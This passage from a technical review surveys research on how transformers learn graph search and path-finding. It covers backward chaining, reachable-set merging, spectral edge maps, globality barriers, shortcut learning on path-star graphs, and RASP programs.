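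One example is a tree with the edges 1→2, 1→3, 3→4, 3→5 and 5→6, where the current vertex is 1 and the goal is 6. The first layer copies the source of each edge into the token of its target, much like the copying layer in Ma and Sojoudi's construction. It also copies the goal to the last position, where the model produces its answer. The head in layer 2 finds the edge that ends at 6 and copies its source, 5. Layer 3 finds the edge that ends at 5 and copies 3, and layer 4 finds the edge that ends at 3 and copies 1. The model reached 3 just before the current vertex, so it outputs 3.

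Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. It suits trees because each vertex has only one parent, so a route upwards never branches. The last token can therefore store a single route, whereas the tokens in the handwritten search must store sets of vertices. Both methods advance one edge per layer. The six-layer model needs one layer for copying, so it can climb five edges.

Probes gave evidence for the copying step. When a probe predicted both ends of an edge from the edge's target token, its F1 score rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00, the maximum, after it.

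For the climb itself, Brinkmann and colleagues used an intervention called causal scrubbing. If their explanation is right, the head in layer ℓ writes the vertex that is ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. Its output should then be interchangeable between two trees that have the same vertex in that place, however much they differ elsewhere. They swapped the outputs and computed

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

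where the three losses are those of the model after the swap, of uniform guessing and of the intact model. The result is 1 if the swap does no harm and 0 if it leaves the model no better than guessing. It was close to 1 for paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the explanation still fitted the heads in the first four layers, but not those in the last two.

For these longer paths, the model also chains backwards from other vertices in parallel. It stores the partial routes in what Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, which are tokens it doesn't otherwise need, such as separators. The tokens in the edge list come before the goal and can't attend to it, so the starting points of the routes they store can't depend on it. If the last token holds a route from B to the goal and a register token holds one from A to B, the model can join the two and climb several edges at once. When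 Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the contents of the register tokens with those from another tree, the output did not change for paths of up to four edges and hardly changed for five, but the effect was large for longer paths.

The last two layers also apply a heuristic in which each edge raises the score of its source and lowers the score of its target. These effects roughly cancel for an inner vertex, while a leaf's score only falls. The heads ignore edges that start at the current vertex, so its children's scores are not lowered, and a child with children of its own gets a net increase. The heuristic works well on long paths, because a tree of 16 vertices then has few vertices left for side branches, and many of these branches are single leaves.

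The method is therefore exact up to five edges and partly heuristic beyond that. The analysis covers only one model and only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although the model was trained on edges in random order. Preliminary observations suggested that the model uses similar mechanisms for other orders, with different register tokens.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) gives a hand-built counterpart, a one-layer transformer that climbs from the goal to the root. It outputs each vertex it reaches, so it needs one output step per edge instead of one layer per edge.

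### Merging sets of reachable vertices

In a general directed graph, a vertex can have several parents, so a single backward route is no longer enough. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer models on acyclic directed graphs with up to 41 vertices. Given a start and a goal, the model must output the next vertex on a path between them.

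The difficulty depends on how far ahead the model must search, which Saparov and colleagues call the lookahead. It is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong route, whichever is shorter, because the model can also identify the right route by ruling out all the wrong ones. With the edges 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 4→1, a search from 8 to 6 has a lookahead of 2.

The experiments compared three sources of training graphs. In simple random graphs, the lookahead is usually 1 or 2 and almost never exceeds 6. Star graphs consist of chains that radiate from the start vertex. The third source, called balanced, produces every lookahead up to 20 equally often. It builds several branches of nearly equal length, then adds a chain that leads into the start vertex, as well as extra vertices with random connections. Without these additions, a model could use clues such as the start being the only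 vertex with no incoming edges.

Each model saw 883 million examples. The table shows its accuracy on new graphs, in per cent:

| Trained on | Random graphs | Stars | Lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 16 | Lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 50 | 49 |
| Stars | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
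| Balanced, up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 49 |

At a lookahead of 20, a graph with 41 vertices has room for only two long branches, so 49% accuracy is no better than guessing. The model trained on random graphs almost always succeeded on new random graphs but could not search five steps ahead.

To find out what the successful models do, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the computation separately for each input:

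1. They changed individual attention weights in the last layer, to zero or to a large value, and kept those whose change clearly lowered the score of the model's answer.
2. They did the same in earlier layers, and also kept weights that strongly affected the important ones in the last layer.
3. For each important weight, they replaced vertex names or erased positions in the input to find out what information the attention depended on.
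4. Starting from the first layer, they checked whether earlier steps could have delivered that information, and discarded any step that did not lead to the output.

This procedure doesn't require a guess about the algorithm in advance. One-hot labels for vertices and positions made the information easier to trace.

The recovered algorithm searches from all vertices at once. Each vertex's token holds a set of vertices it can reach, and in each layer it adds the set held by a vertex at the edge of its own set. In the chain 1→2→3→4→5, vertex 1 starts with {1, 2}. It copies {2, 3} from vertex 2, which gives it {1, 2, 3}. Vertex 3 has meanwhile extended its own set to {3, 4, 5}, so in the next layer vertex 1 copies that set and has every vertex up to 5. The search may also run backwards, with each token holding the vertices that lead to it.

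This is the list-copying method, which can double the distance in each layer. The trained models do not always double it. In the balanced model, between 69% and 86% of the merges used the largest sets available. That model had more layers than it needed, because five doublings could cover 32 edges even if the first layer only joined the two ends of each edge. Saparov and colleagues think this spare capacity explains why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 succeeded at 13 and 14 but failed at larger ones. A hand-built doubling circuit with the same number of layers would have continued to work beyond 14.

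They counted an example as explained if, for every vertex on the path, they found an unbroken series of merges that carried that vertex's information to the final token. By this measure, they explained 92% to 99% of examples in the balanced model, depending on the type of graph, and at most 5% in an untrained model.

However, these percentages are high even where models fail. At a lookahead of 5, the model trained on random graphs was right only 26% of the time, but the procedure still explained 88% of its examples. At a lookahead of 19, the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 was right 50% of the time, and the procedure explained 84% of its examples. The merges seem to bring the right information to the last token without ensuring that the model picks the right vertex. The criterion also covers only vertices on the path, so it doesn't establish that every token holds a complete set. Saparov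 and colleagues accept that the models may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside the merging.

### Larger graphs are harder to learn

Saparov and colleagues then trained eight-layer models on balanced graphs of increasing size, with 14 random seeds for each size. After 236 million examples, the share of runs that had learned the training task fell towards zero as the maximum size approached 50 vertices. Eight layers of doubling would be more than enough for such graphs, so depth was not the obstacle.

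Increasing the number of parameters from 0.9 million to 60.4 million did not help on graphs of up to 31 vertices. Larger models reached an early plateau in the loss sooner, but the amount of training needed to get past it showed no clear relation to size. Models with the causal attention and position encoding typical of current language models had the same difficulty, as did models that received the edges as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

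Training still became harder on larger graphs when models wrote out the search step by step. In one version, the model received a partly completed depth-first search and had to name the next vertex. Three layers were enough for all the graph sizes tested, which fits Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer construction. Larger models learned from fewer examples but needed more computation in total. A second version, which split each step into choosing a visited vertex with an unvisited child and then naming the child, gave similar results. Ma and Sojoudi's models learned depth-first search reliably, but their copying layer was already in place, while these models had to learn everything from random weights.

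Saparov and colleagues (2025) conclude that larger models will probably not learn to search robustly through standard training. They tested models of up to 60 million parameters, trained from scratch for a limited time. They suggest that much larger models, looped transformers or training that starts with easy graphs might do better.

### Shortest paths from a map of the edges

The models in *Spectral Journey* had two layers, too few to follow long paths one edge at a time. Each model received the edges of a connected, undirected graph with 3 to 10 vertices and had to write out a shortest path between two given vertices. The two-layer models reached 99.42% accuracy on new graphs, but one-layer models could not learn the task.

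The paper found no evidence that the model uses dynamic programming, the principle behind BFS and Dijkstra's algorithm, which compute longer distances from shorter ones. The order of learning also suggests that it does not. The model learned single-edge paths first and then improved on all longer paths together, whereas a model learning to search level by level would more likely have learned them in order of length.

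A separator token follows each edge in the input and seems to represent that edge after the first layer. In the second layer, some heads attend to the edges at the current vertex and others to the edges at the target. The model thus appears to compare edges, which leaves the question of how it identifies the ones that are close together.

The proposed answer uses the line graph, which has one vertex for each edge of the original graph and joins two vertices if their edges share an endpoint. Without its isolated vertex, the graph drawn in the first section has edges 1–3, 1–4, 3–4 and 2–4. Its line graph joins every pair of these except 1–3 and 2–4, which share no endpoint.

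A spectral embedding turns the line graph into a map. It uses the matrix

I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2),

where A is now the adjacency matrix of the line graph and D has its numbers of neighbours on the diagonal. The eigenvectors of this matrix assign a number to each edge. Those with small eigenvalues tend to give similar numbers to edges that are close together, so they can serve as coordinates. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector reflects only the numbers of neighbours. The next two give:

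| Edge | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1–4 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 3–4 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 2–4 | −0.71 | 0 |

*Spectral Journey* uses these maps to derive an algorithm called Spectral Line Navigation. At each step, the algorithm compares the edges at the current vertex with the edges at the target, finds the closest pair and follows the current vertex's edge from that pair. To get from vertex 1 to vertex 2, it compares 1–3 and 1–4 with 2–4. On the first coordinate alone, 1–3 is 1.41 away from 2–4 and 1–4 is 0.71 away, so the algorithm moves to vertex 4. At vertex 4, the closest pair is 2–4 and itself, at distance 0, so the algorithm follows that edge to vertex 2.

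One coordinate is not always enough. To get from 1 to 3, the algorithm should take the edge 1–3, which is at distance 0 from the target's edges because it is one of them. But 1–4 and 3–4 have the same first coordinate, so they are also at distance 0 from each other, and the algorithm may detour through 4. The second coordinate separates 1–4 from 3–4. Using every coordinate doesn't work either, because all pairs of different edges are then almost equally far apart.

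The algorithm found a shortest path in 99.32% of the test cases, and a single coordinate was enough for about 80% of the graphs. For the others, the number of coordinates seems to have been chosen to make the search succeed, which would require knowing the answer. If so, 99.32% is the share of cases that some number of coordinates can solve, and a version with a fixed number would score lower.

### Correlation and matching accuracy

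The evidence that the trained model uses such a map is a correlation. In the four-head model, distances between edges in the first layer's output correlated at 0.92 with distances in the spectral embedding, with both measured in four coordinates. The match is strong, but any representation that places neighbouring edges close together would resemble the spectral one to some extent, especially in graphs of at most ten vertices.

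The correlation also describes an average over 100 versions of each graph with different vertex names and edge orders, but the model has to answer from a single input, with whatever distances it has there. Within that input, a token can attend only to earlier edges, so it can't account for connections that appear later. *Spectral Journey* acknowledges that the model therefore can't reproduce the embedding exactly.

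The similar accuracy of the model and Spectral Line Navigation adds little evidence that the model uses that algorithm, because any two methods that are right more than 99% of the time will agree on nearly every graph. BFS, which the paper rejects as an explanation, would match the model's correct answers just as well. It would be more informative to test whether Spectral Line Navigation fails on the same graphs as the model, whose mistakes were concentrated on graphs with many paths only slightly longer than the shortest.

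The paper does test one prediction, that the model should need a width of more than 45 because a full line-graph matrix for 10 vertices can have 45 rows. Models of width 64 and above learned the task, while one of width 32 did not, although it succeeded when graphs had at most 25 edges. But a model that simply recorded all the edges could also need more width for more edges, and it isn't clear why a method that works with a few coordinates should need the full matrix.

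One could separate these possibilities by intervening, for example by moving the vector of a wrong edge closer to the target's edges and checking whether the model then follows that edge. Brinkmann and colleagues' swaps are stronger evidence because they are interventions. They either changed what should matter under the explanation or kept it the same while changing everything else, and the model behaved as predicted.

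### Next to the hand-built circuits

| | What a token stores | How far information travels | Exactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten search of Wang and colleagues | The set of vertices reached | One more edge per layer | Exact if there are enough layers |
| Matrix powers of Ye and colleagues | Numbers of walks to every vertex | Up to three times as far per layer | Exact for connectivity up to 3^L edges |
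| Trained on trees by Brinkmann and colleagues | A single route upwards | One edge per layer, more when routes merge | Exact up to five edges, then partly guesses |
| Trained on directed graphs by Saparov and colleagues | A set of reachable vertices | Up to twice as far per layer | Nearly always right within the training range |
| Trained on small graphs in *Spectral Journey* | Probably an edge's place on a map | No fixed distance per layer | Approximate |

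Two of the trained models use variants of the hand-built constructions, adapted to their training graphs, for example by storing single routes in trees. The merging model comes closest to a hand-built circuit, and its training graphs were designed to make shortcuts useless. The spectral method tolerates small errors in distance because it only needs the closest edge to choose the next vertex. It also never has to detect that no path exists, because all its graphs were connected.

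These studies differ in depth, input format, task and graphs, so they don't show which difference led to which algorithm. Architecture can also matter. *MINAR* (2026) extracts a circuit for the Bellman–Ford algorithm from a graph neural network that predicts shortest-path distances. In Bellman–Ford, every vertex repeatedly updates its distance using those of its neighbours, so each round of updates corresponds to one round of message passing in the network. Even so, a network trained on Bellman–Ford and BFS together had learned a shortcut.

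### Graphs that the model has memorised

Training can also lead models to rely on memory more than search. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained five-layer models on small graphs all taken from one larger graph. Circuit tracing replaces parts of a model with more readable components and estimates how much each contributes to an output. When the model had to find the path 4–5–7, the trace showed it combining the edges 4–5 and 5–7 to predict vertex 5, much as the models above join edges into routes.

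But the model had also memorised the larger graph. Given a single vertex and no edges, it could output the vertex's neighbours. When the larger graph had only 10 vertices, the model learned to find paths in it before it learned to use only the edges present in the input. With 50 vertices, some of its paths used edges from the larger graph that were missing from the input. A model trained on pieces of the same graph can often use memorised edges as successfully as edges read from the input.

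*ALPINE* (2024) studies transformers that learn paths in one fixed graph, and proves that a simplified transformer stores the adjacency matrix and part of the reachability relation. The simplified transformer doesn't learn certain connections that follow only from combining others, such as A reaching C because A reaches B and B reaches C.

### A search for search in Llama

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, looked for graph search in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer language model. The prompt described rooms connected in a small tree and asked a yes-or-no question about a path. They treated the two room names with the most similar vectors in each layer as that layer's search step. On average, only 18% of the steps matched a breadth-first search in the right order, and 24% matched a depth-first search. The 70-billion-parameter version gave similar results.

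The final token attended significantly more to the correct path than to the wrong one in 14 layers, and less in three. In *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?* (2025), a short account of the same study, Eberle and colleagues conclude that the model gradually shifts towards the correct path instead of searching step by step.

The mismatch with BFS and depth-first search is weak evidence against search in general, because the test assumes that each layer handles one edge or one vertex. Saparov and colleagues' models would probably fail the test too, since they merge the sets of many vertices in the same layer. The shift in attention is also only a correlation. It could help produce the answer or follow from an answer the model has already computed by other means.

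## Solutions that exist but that training misses

Two layers of matrix powering can connect vertices up to nine edges apart. But in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), a transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn to connect vertices seven edges apart, even after 100,000 training steps on 512 new graphs each. The researchers designed the task so that shortcuts such as degree counting would not work. Without such shortcuts, gradient descent seems to have had no partial solution to improve on. Most of the evidence on such failures comes from small transformers trained from scratch on one task, and small changes to the training data can reverse the outcome.

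### One long cycle or two short ones

The task is a variant of the one-versus-two-cycle problem. The model must decide whether a path joins two given vertices of a graph. Half of the graphs are a single cycle of 2n vertices, with the two given vertices on opposite sides. The other half are two separate cycles of n vertices each, with one of the given vertices in each cycle.

For n = 3, the graph is either a hexagon or two triangles. Both graphs have six edges, and in both, six of the 15 pairs of edges share a vertex. A model that uses only two edges therefore can't distinguish the graphs, even if it is also given the vertices in the question. Three edges can be enough, because 6 of the hexagon's 20 sets of three edges form a path over four vertices, which is impossible in a triangle.

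In general, any n − 1 edges look the same in both kinds of graph. A model that combines fewer than n edges does no better than chance, so no partial solution lowers the loss.

Abbe and colleagues turn this into a measure called the globality degree. It is the smallest number k for which some set S of k input positions satisfies

I(X_S, P; Y) ≥ n^(−c)

for some constant c. X_S stands for the tokens at those positions, P for the number of times each token occurs in the whole input, and Y for the answer. I is the mutual information, which is zero if the tokens and counts reveal nothing about the answer. The globality of the cycle task is at least n.

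The definition includes the counts because a model can easily collect them, and in an edge list they reveal each vertex's degree. Connectivity in ordinary random graphs therefore has low globality. A transformer trained on random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges was over 80% accurate after about 2,000 steps, apparently by using degrees. On the cycle task, the amount of training needed grew roughly exponentially with n, even for models with 25 and 85 million parameters.

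Abbe and colleagues conjecture that transformers can efficiently learn to beat guessing exactly when the globality stays constant as the input grows. They prove only that high globality prevents learning, and only for one variant of the cycle task. In this variant, the vertices form n levels of three, with random one-to-one connections from each level to the next and from the last back to the first. The edges form one cycle of 3n vertices with probability 2/3, and three cycles of n otherwise. Without knowing the connections between one pair of neighbouring levels, these probabilities stay the same, whatever the other edges are. The proof assumes random starting weights and gradient descent with limited precision or added noise, so it doesn't cover pretrained models.

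Parity has the same problem, because knowing all the bits but one reveals nothing about the answer. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' four-layer construction shows that suitable weights exist. But in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026), transformers could not even fit their training data on parity, which suggests that optimisation was the obstacle. Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do against the results of training. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy, which often rest on hand-built weights.

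The barrier in the cycle task disappears if the training examples include a depth-first search from the first vertex. Each step then only requires finding the next edge, so the globality falls to 3, and transformers learned the task easily as n grew. The examples have to show the steps, because Abbe and colleagues extend their theorem to models that can write intermediate tokens but receive no examples of what to write.

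A model trained to write out searches of 6 steps in 24-vertex graphs failed when the search took 12. It succeeded when Abbe and colleagues hid all but the latest step, so that the model had to learn a single step it could repeat.

### Learning long compositions from short ones

Easier examples can also supply the missing signal, as Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. Each input contains k permutations σ₁, …, σₖ of N items and a starting item x. The model has to alternate them with k hidden permutations π₁, …, πₖ, which are the same for every input:

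f(σ, x) = σₖ(πₖ( … σ₁(π₁(x)) … )).

This task resembles the k-hop task of Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, except that the model must also store the hidden permutations in its weights. If k is a power of two, a hand-built transformer needs log₂ k + 1 layers. The first layer computes one step, which combines a hidden permutation with a given one, and each further layer doubles the number of steps computed.

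Finding these weights is very hard if every training example has the full length k. The proof applies to methods that learn only from approximate averages over the data, a common model of gradient descent. Such a method needs either a number of examples or an amount of computation that grows exponentially with k, even though about kN log N examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations. Very many possible sets of permutations produce answers that agree with one another hardly more often than chance, so the averages give little information about which set is right.

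One-step examples avoid this. Suppose the answer is σ₁(π₁(x)) and attention starts out uniform. The token for position π₁(x) of σ₁ always contains the answer, while tokens from the other permutations contain it only by chance. The gradient therefore increases attention to that token, which stores π₁ in the weights. Once the first layer works, two-step examples give the second layer the same kind of signal, and the pattern continues through later layers. If training uses examples of 1, 2, 4 and more steps in that order, the number of examples needed grows only as k⁴N⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors.

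Training on a mix of all these lengths from the start also works. A layer receives no useful gradient while the layer below it still attends uniformly, so the layers learn from the bottom up without a schedule. The proof fixes the value matrices in advance and omits feed-forward layers, but a standard transformer behaved similarly in an experiment. It learned four-step compositions from 100,000 mixed examples of one, two and four steps, and failed when trained only on four-step examples.

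### A shortcut that hides the planning step

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) describe a task in which the correct answer makes learning harder. The task uses path-star graphs, the stars with arms of equal length that Noroozizadeh and colleagues later had models memorise. Here, each input instead lists, in random order, the edges of a new star with d arms, and names the centre and the tip of one arm. The model must write the path between them.

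For example, the arms might be 1→2→3→4 and 1→5→6→7, with 7 as the goal. The answer is 1, 5, 6, 7. A model could find it by tracing the path back from 7, since only one edge leads to each vertex.

Language models usually train by teacher forcing, in which the model is given the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. Given 5, it can find 6 by looking for the edge that starts at 5, and then find 7 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Only the first step away from the centre requires tracing the path back, and once the model has learned the shortcut, the other steps no longer provide a signal for learning to do that. The model then has to learn a whole chain of lookups from one token, with no partial credit for getting some of them right.

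The trained models fitted 200,000 graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm only about 1/d of the time. This happened with a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, which is not a transformer. According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), the failure occurred even with two arms and paths of five vertices, nine vertices in all.

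Two further tests support the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a randomly chosen first step, nearly all of them followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When they reversed the answers, so that the path began at the goal, even models trained from scratch could learn the task. In a third test, they replaced the visible part of the answer with a meaningless token. The models then learned the task only on some of the easier graphs, where they learned the vertices nearest the goal first.

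### Smaller tasks inside the same task

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes that this failure reveals a basic weakness of next-token prediction. The original task still defeated an eight-layer transformer on graphs of nine vertices, although it saw new graphs throughout training. But several changes to the training made small path-star graphs learnable:

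| Change | Smaller task that it creates |
|---|---|
| Hide parts of the visible answer | Find a vertex several edges away |
| Rank all later vertices on the path at every step | Look several edges ahead at every step |
| Train on certain branching trees, test on stars | Choose a branch in a small part of the tree |
| Choose the goal from anywhere on the arm | Trace back a shorter distance |
| Vary the length of the arms | Solve shorter arms first |

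The last two changes leave the shortcut fully available, so blocking it isn't necessary. Frydenlund argues that the changes help because each gives the model easier versions of the same search. This argument agrees with the results on compositions and explains why Saparov and colleagues' models, which trained on many search depths, learned to search star graphs.

Following an arm may be harder than choosing one. In another experiment, models first had to write the two ends of every arm, and they learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. They could name the first vertex of an arm but couldn't find its tip, although there was only one route to follow.

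None of the changes worked reliably on graphs with many arms or long arms. Their success also depended on other details of the setup: choosing the goal from anywhere on the arm succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs when Frydenlund went back to a fixed set of training graphs, 100 vertex names and a question placed after the graph.

### Training at a single depth

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the shortcut by asking only for the first vertex on the correct arm. They trained each model on arms of a single length, so it had no easier examples to build on. An eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned the task for arms of three edges, except when there were very many arms. It failed at four edges, and adding layers or attention heads did not help.

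Xu and colleagues contrast this with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported. But the five-vertex paths in the earlier work have four edges, and the new model also failed at that length.

Large language models went only slightly further without written reasoning. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five edges after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, reached seven with examples in its prompt. These figures are generous because a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of arms.

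The best models trained on arms of five edges could also solve arms of up to eight. Models trained directly on six, seven or eight edges never did better than guessing. Weights that solve eight edges therefore exist, but training found them only when the examples were easier. When the models could write out the path back from the goal, they learned to search 20 edges after just 20 training updates.

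Changing the prediction target can help as well. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), a two-layer transformer that predicts two tokens at once learns to work backwards from the goal on a very small star graph. An eight-layer model showed the same attention patterns on stars with five arms.

Diffusion language models, which can fill in an answer in any order, reached nearly perfect accuracy on path-star graphs in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026). They got a reliable learning signal only by working backwards from the goal, and in some runs they never learned to do this.

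### Paths in a memorised graph

Training can also miss a solution when the graph is stored in the weights instead of given in the input. *ALPINE* describes a transformer with one layer and one head that can find paths in one fixed directed graph. From the current vertex i, with target t, it should choose a vertex k that has an edge from i and can reach t. It can do this by storing the edges in its feed-forward part and reachability in its attention part.

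For the learning theorem, a simplified model chooses k with a probability proportional to

exp(Mᵢₖ + Vₜₖ),

where M and V are trained tables for edges and reachability. The gradient for Vₜₖ compares how often k follows another vertex on training paths to t with how often the model expects it to. If k never does so, the gradient can only push Vₜₖ down, even if k can in fact reach t.

Suppose the training paths are 1→2→3, 3→4→5 and 1→6. Together they show that vertex 1 can reach vertex 5 through 2. But the only training path to 5 starts at 3, so V records only that 4 and 5 lie on the way to 5. At vertex 1, nothing the model has learned favors 2 over the dead end 6.

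Ordinary transformers showed the same weakness on graphs of 100 to 500 vertices. Even with six layers and six heads, they were usually much less accurate on pairs that they could connect only by joining several training paths. In the one-layer models whose weights *ALPINE* examines, connections that could be inferred only by combining paths had about the same weights as connections that didn't exist. Predicting several tokens at once strengthens some of the inferred connections, according to a follow-up, *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025).

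### Maps that training finds and maps that it misses

A model can infer unseen connections if it stores the vertices as points on a suitable map. For example, in a two-dimensional grid whose edges lead only right or up, a path leads from one vertex to another exactly when neither coordinate decreases. The models in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* learned from pairs of vertices labelled as connected or not. Four-layer transformers learned these two-dimensional grids well, but grids with more dimensions were harder. The models performed poorly on graphs made of many separate chains, where increasing model size helped less than on grids.

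The paper's explanation is that separate chains don't fit as easily into a space with few dimensions. Yet two dimensions are always enough. The chains A→B→C and D→E→F, for example, can have these coordinates:

| A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | (4, −2) | (5, −1) |

Both coordinates increase along each chain, and any move between chains lowers one of them. The rule for grids therefore works here too. This means a simple map exists, but training has trouble finding it.

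The number of connected pairs may matter. A grid of 10 by 10 vertices has 2,925 of them, while ten chains of ten vertices have only 450, so the model has fewer facts to infer a map from. This would also explain why the task became easier with longer chains but the same number of them.

On memorised path-star graphs, training does find a useful map, the spatial arrangement that Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed. Their stars had up to 50,000 vertices and arms of six to ten edges. Xu and colleagues' small transformer, which was given graphs in the input, managed only three edges. Even when Noroozizadeh and colleagues' models were trained on 75% of the arms, and only to predict the first vertex on the way to the tip, they were sometimes 100% accurate on the remaining arms.

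The map places the vertices of an arm close together, so the model can choose the centre's neighbour closest to the tip. The map forms even when the model trains only on single edges. In a very small star, a lookup table of edges appeared after two training steps, and the map appeared only after about 100.

When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the vertex embeddings, the embeddings couldn't form a map of the graph, and the models failed to learn to combine edges. The simplified model in *ALPINE* also has fixed embeddings, which may be why it can't infer new connections. The ordinary transformers in *ALPINE* could adjust their embeddings but still had trouble inferring them. They were trained on paths in only one direction, whereas Noroozizadeh and colleagues' models learned every edge in both directions, which was essential on large star graphs.

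## Whether a simple construction predicts generalisation

Training often misses solutions that people have written down, so it would be useful to predict which ones it will find. Westover and colleagues hoped that the simplicity of BFS would help training find it. A stronger version of this idea is that if a short program for a transformer solves a task at every input length, training will probably find a solution that also works on longer inputs. Testing this requires defining what counts as a program for a transformer.

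### Programs that run on a transformer

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. "Select" compares tokens in pairs and marks the pairs that meet a condition. "Aggregate" gives each token the average of the values at the tokens marked for it, or a default such as 0 if no tokens are marked. Together they act as an attention head. Other operations change each token's values separately, as the feed-forward part does.

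A program that reverses a word of n letters, for example, selects position n − 1 − i for each position i, counting from 0, and aggregates the letters there. In Wang and colleagues' handwritten search, each head that extends the reach corresponds to one select and one aggregate, and the squashing function is a separate operation on each token. RASP has no loops, so a program for the search must spell out every step, and graphs with longer paths need longer programs.

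Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks, using the number of layers and heads that each task's program required. Most reached at least 99.5% accuracy, but the attention patterns clearly matched the program in only one task, counting how often each symbol occurs. On sorting, a model with one layer did about as well as the two-layer program. It seemed to count each symbol and build the sorted sequence from the counts, which is possible when there are few different symbols. When Weiss and colleagues also rewarded models for copying the programs' attention patterns on three tasks, the trained models came close to those patterns. The models could therefore represent the programs, but ordinary training did not specifically favour them.

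*Tracr* (2023), by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It gives every variable in a program its own entries in the residual stream, turns each operation into an attention head or a small feed-forward network, and arranges these in layers. It also requires a special first token, which heads attend to when a program selects nothing. The answer token in the handwritten search serves the same purpose.

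Compiled transformers use a larger residual stream than they need, so Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress it into fewer entries. They trained only the compression and penalised any difference between the layers' outputs and the originals. A compressed sorting model was still almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 would be a perfect match. It apparently stored each symbol's target position as a single number instead of a one-hot vector. Training can therefore change how a model computes its answer even when it starts from a program and is designed to preserve it.

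### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, turned the idea into a conjecture. They defined RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP without operations that seem hard to learn. Its numbers are small integers, and a program can compare positions or move to the next or previous one, but can't do other arithmetic with them. The conjecture says that a transformer that predicts one token at a time is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

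- One transformer can represent the correct next-token rule for all input lengths.
- A simple RASP-L program can express this rule.
- The training data is diverse enough that no shorter program fits it and then fails on longer inputs.

Short programs exist for counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols, and models generalised well on all four tasks. On counting, models trained on sequences of up to 60 tokens were almost perfect at 150 tokens. Zhou and colleagues could find no simple program for addition, parity or copying a string of only two symbols. Models failed to generalise on these tasks, and on addition and parity they were no better than chance on inputs five tokens longer than those in training.

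The best evidence comes from changing the tasks. Labelling the digits and writing the sum from right to left makes the program for addition much shorter, because each step can work out the carry from the previous one. Most models trained on more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every digit. With the same labels but the usual order, they failed on these long carries. Parity became learnable when models wrote down a running result. A different scratchpad made it harder for models to find the most frequent symbol, as the conjecture predicted, because writing the intermediate steps required a more complicated program than writing the answer directly.

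In the path-star experiments, models did much better when they wrote the path starting from the goal. This fits the pattern, although the test graphs were new graphs of the same size as those used in training.

But "no simple program" may only mean that nobody has found one. Even addition in the usual order has a RASP-L program when labels are added, though the program is long, and models learned this kind of addition once the training data contained enough long carries. Zhou and colleagues' conjecture is about how models behave on longer inputs, and they don't claim that trained weights resemble compiled ones.

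It gives little reason to expect generalisation for graph distance in a single pass. If connectivity is outside TC⁰, no fixed number of layers is enough to compute distances in graphs of every size, so the first condition fails. The handwritten search uses more layers as the graph grows. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) explores another option, repeating a RASP-L program in a loop, for tasks such as parity and addition.

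### A proof for an idealised learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove a version of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They replace gradient descent with an idealised learner. Among the transformers that perfectly fit all inputs of length up to n/2, this learner picks one with a nearly minimal penalty for layers, heads, numerical precision, large weights and attention between distant positions. The penalty does not depend on width.

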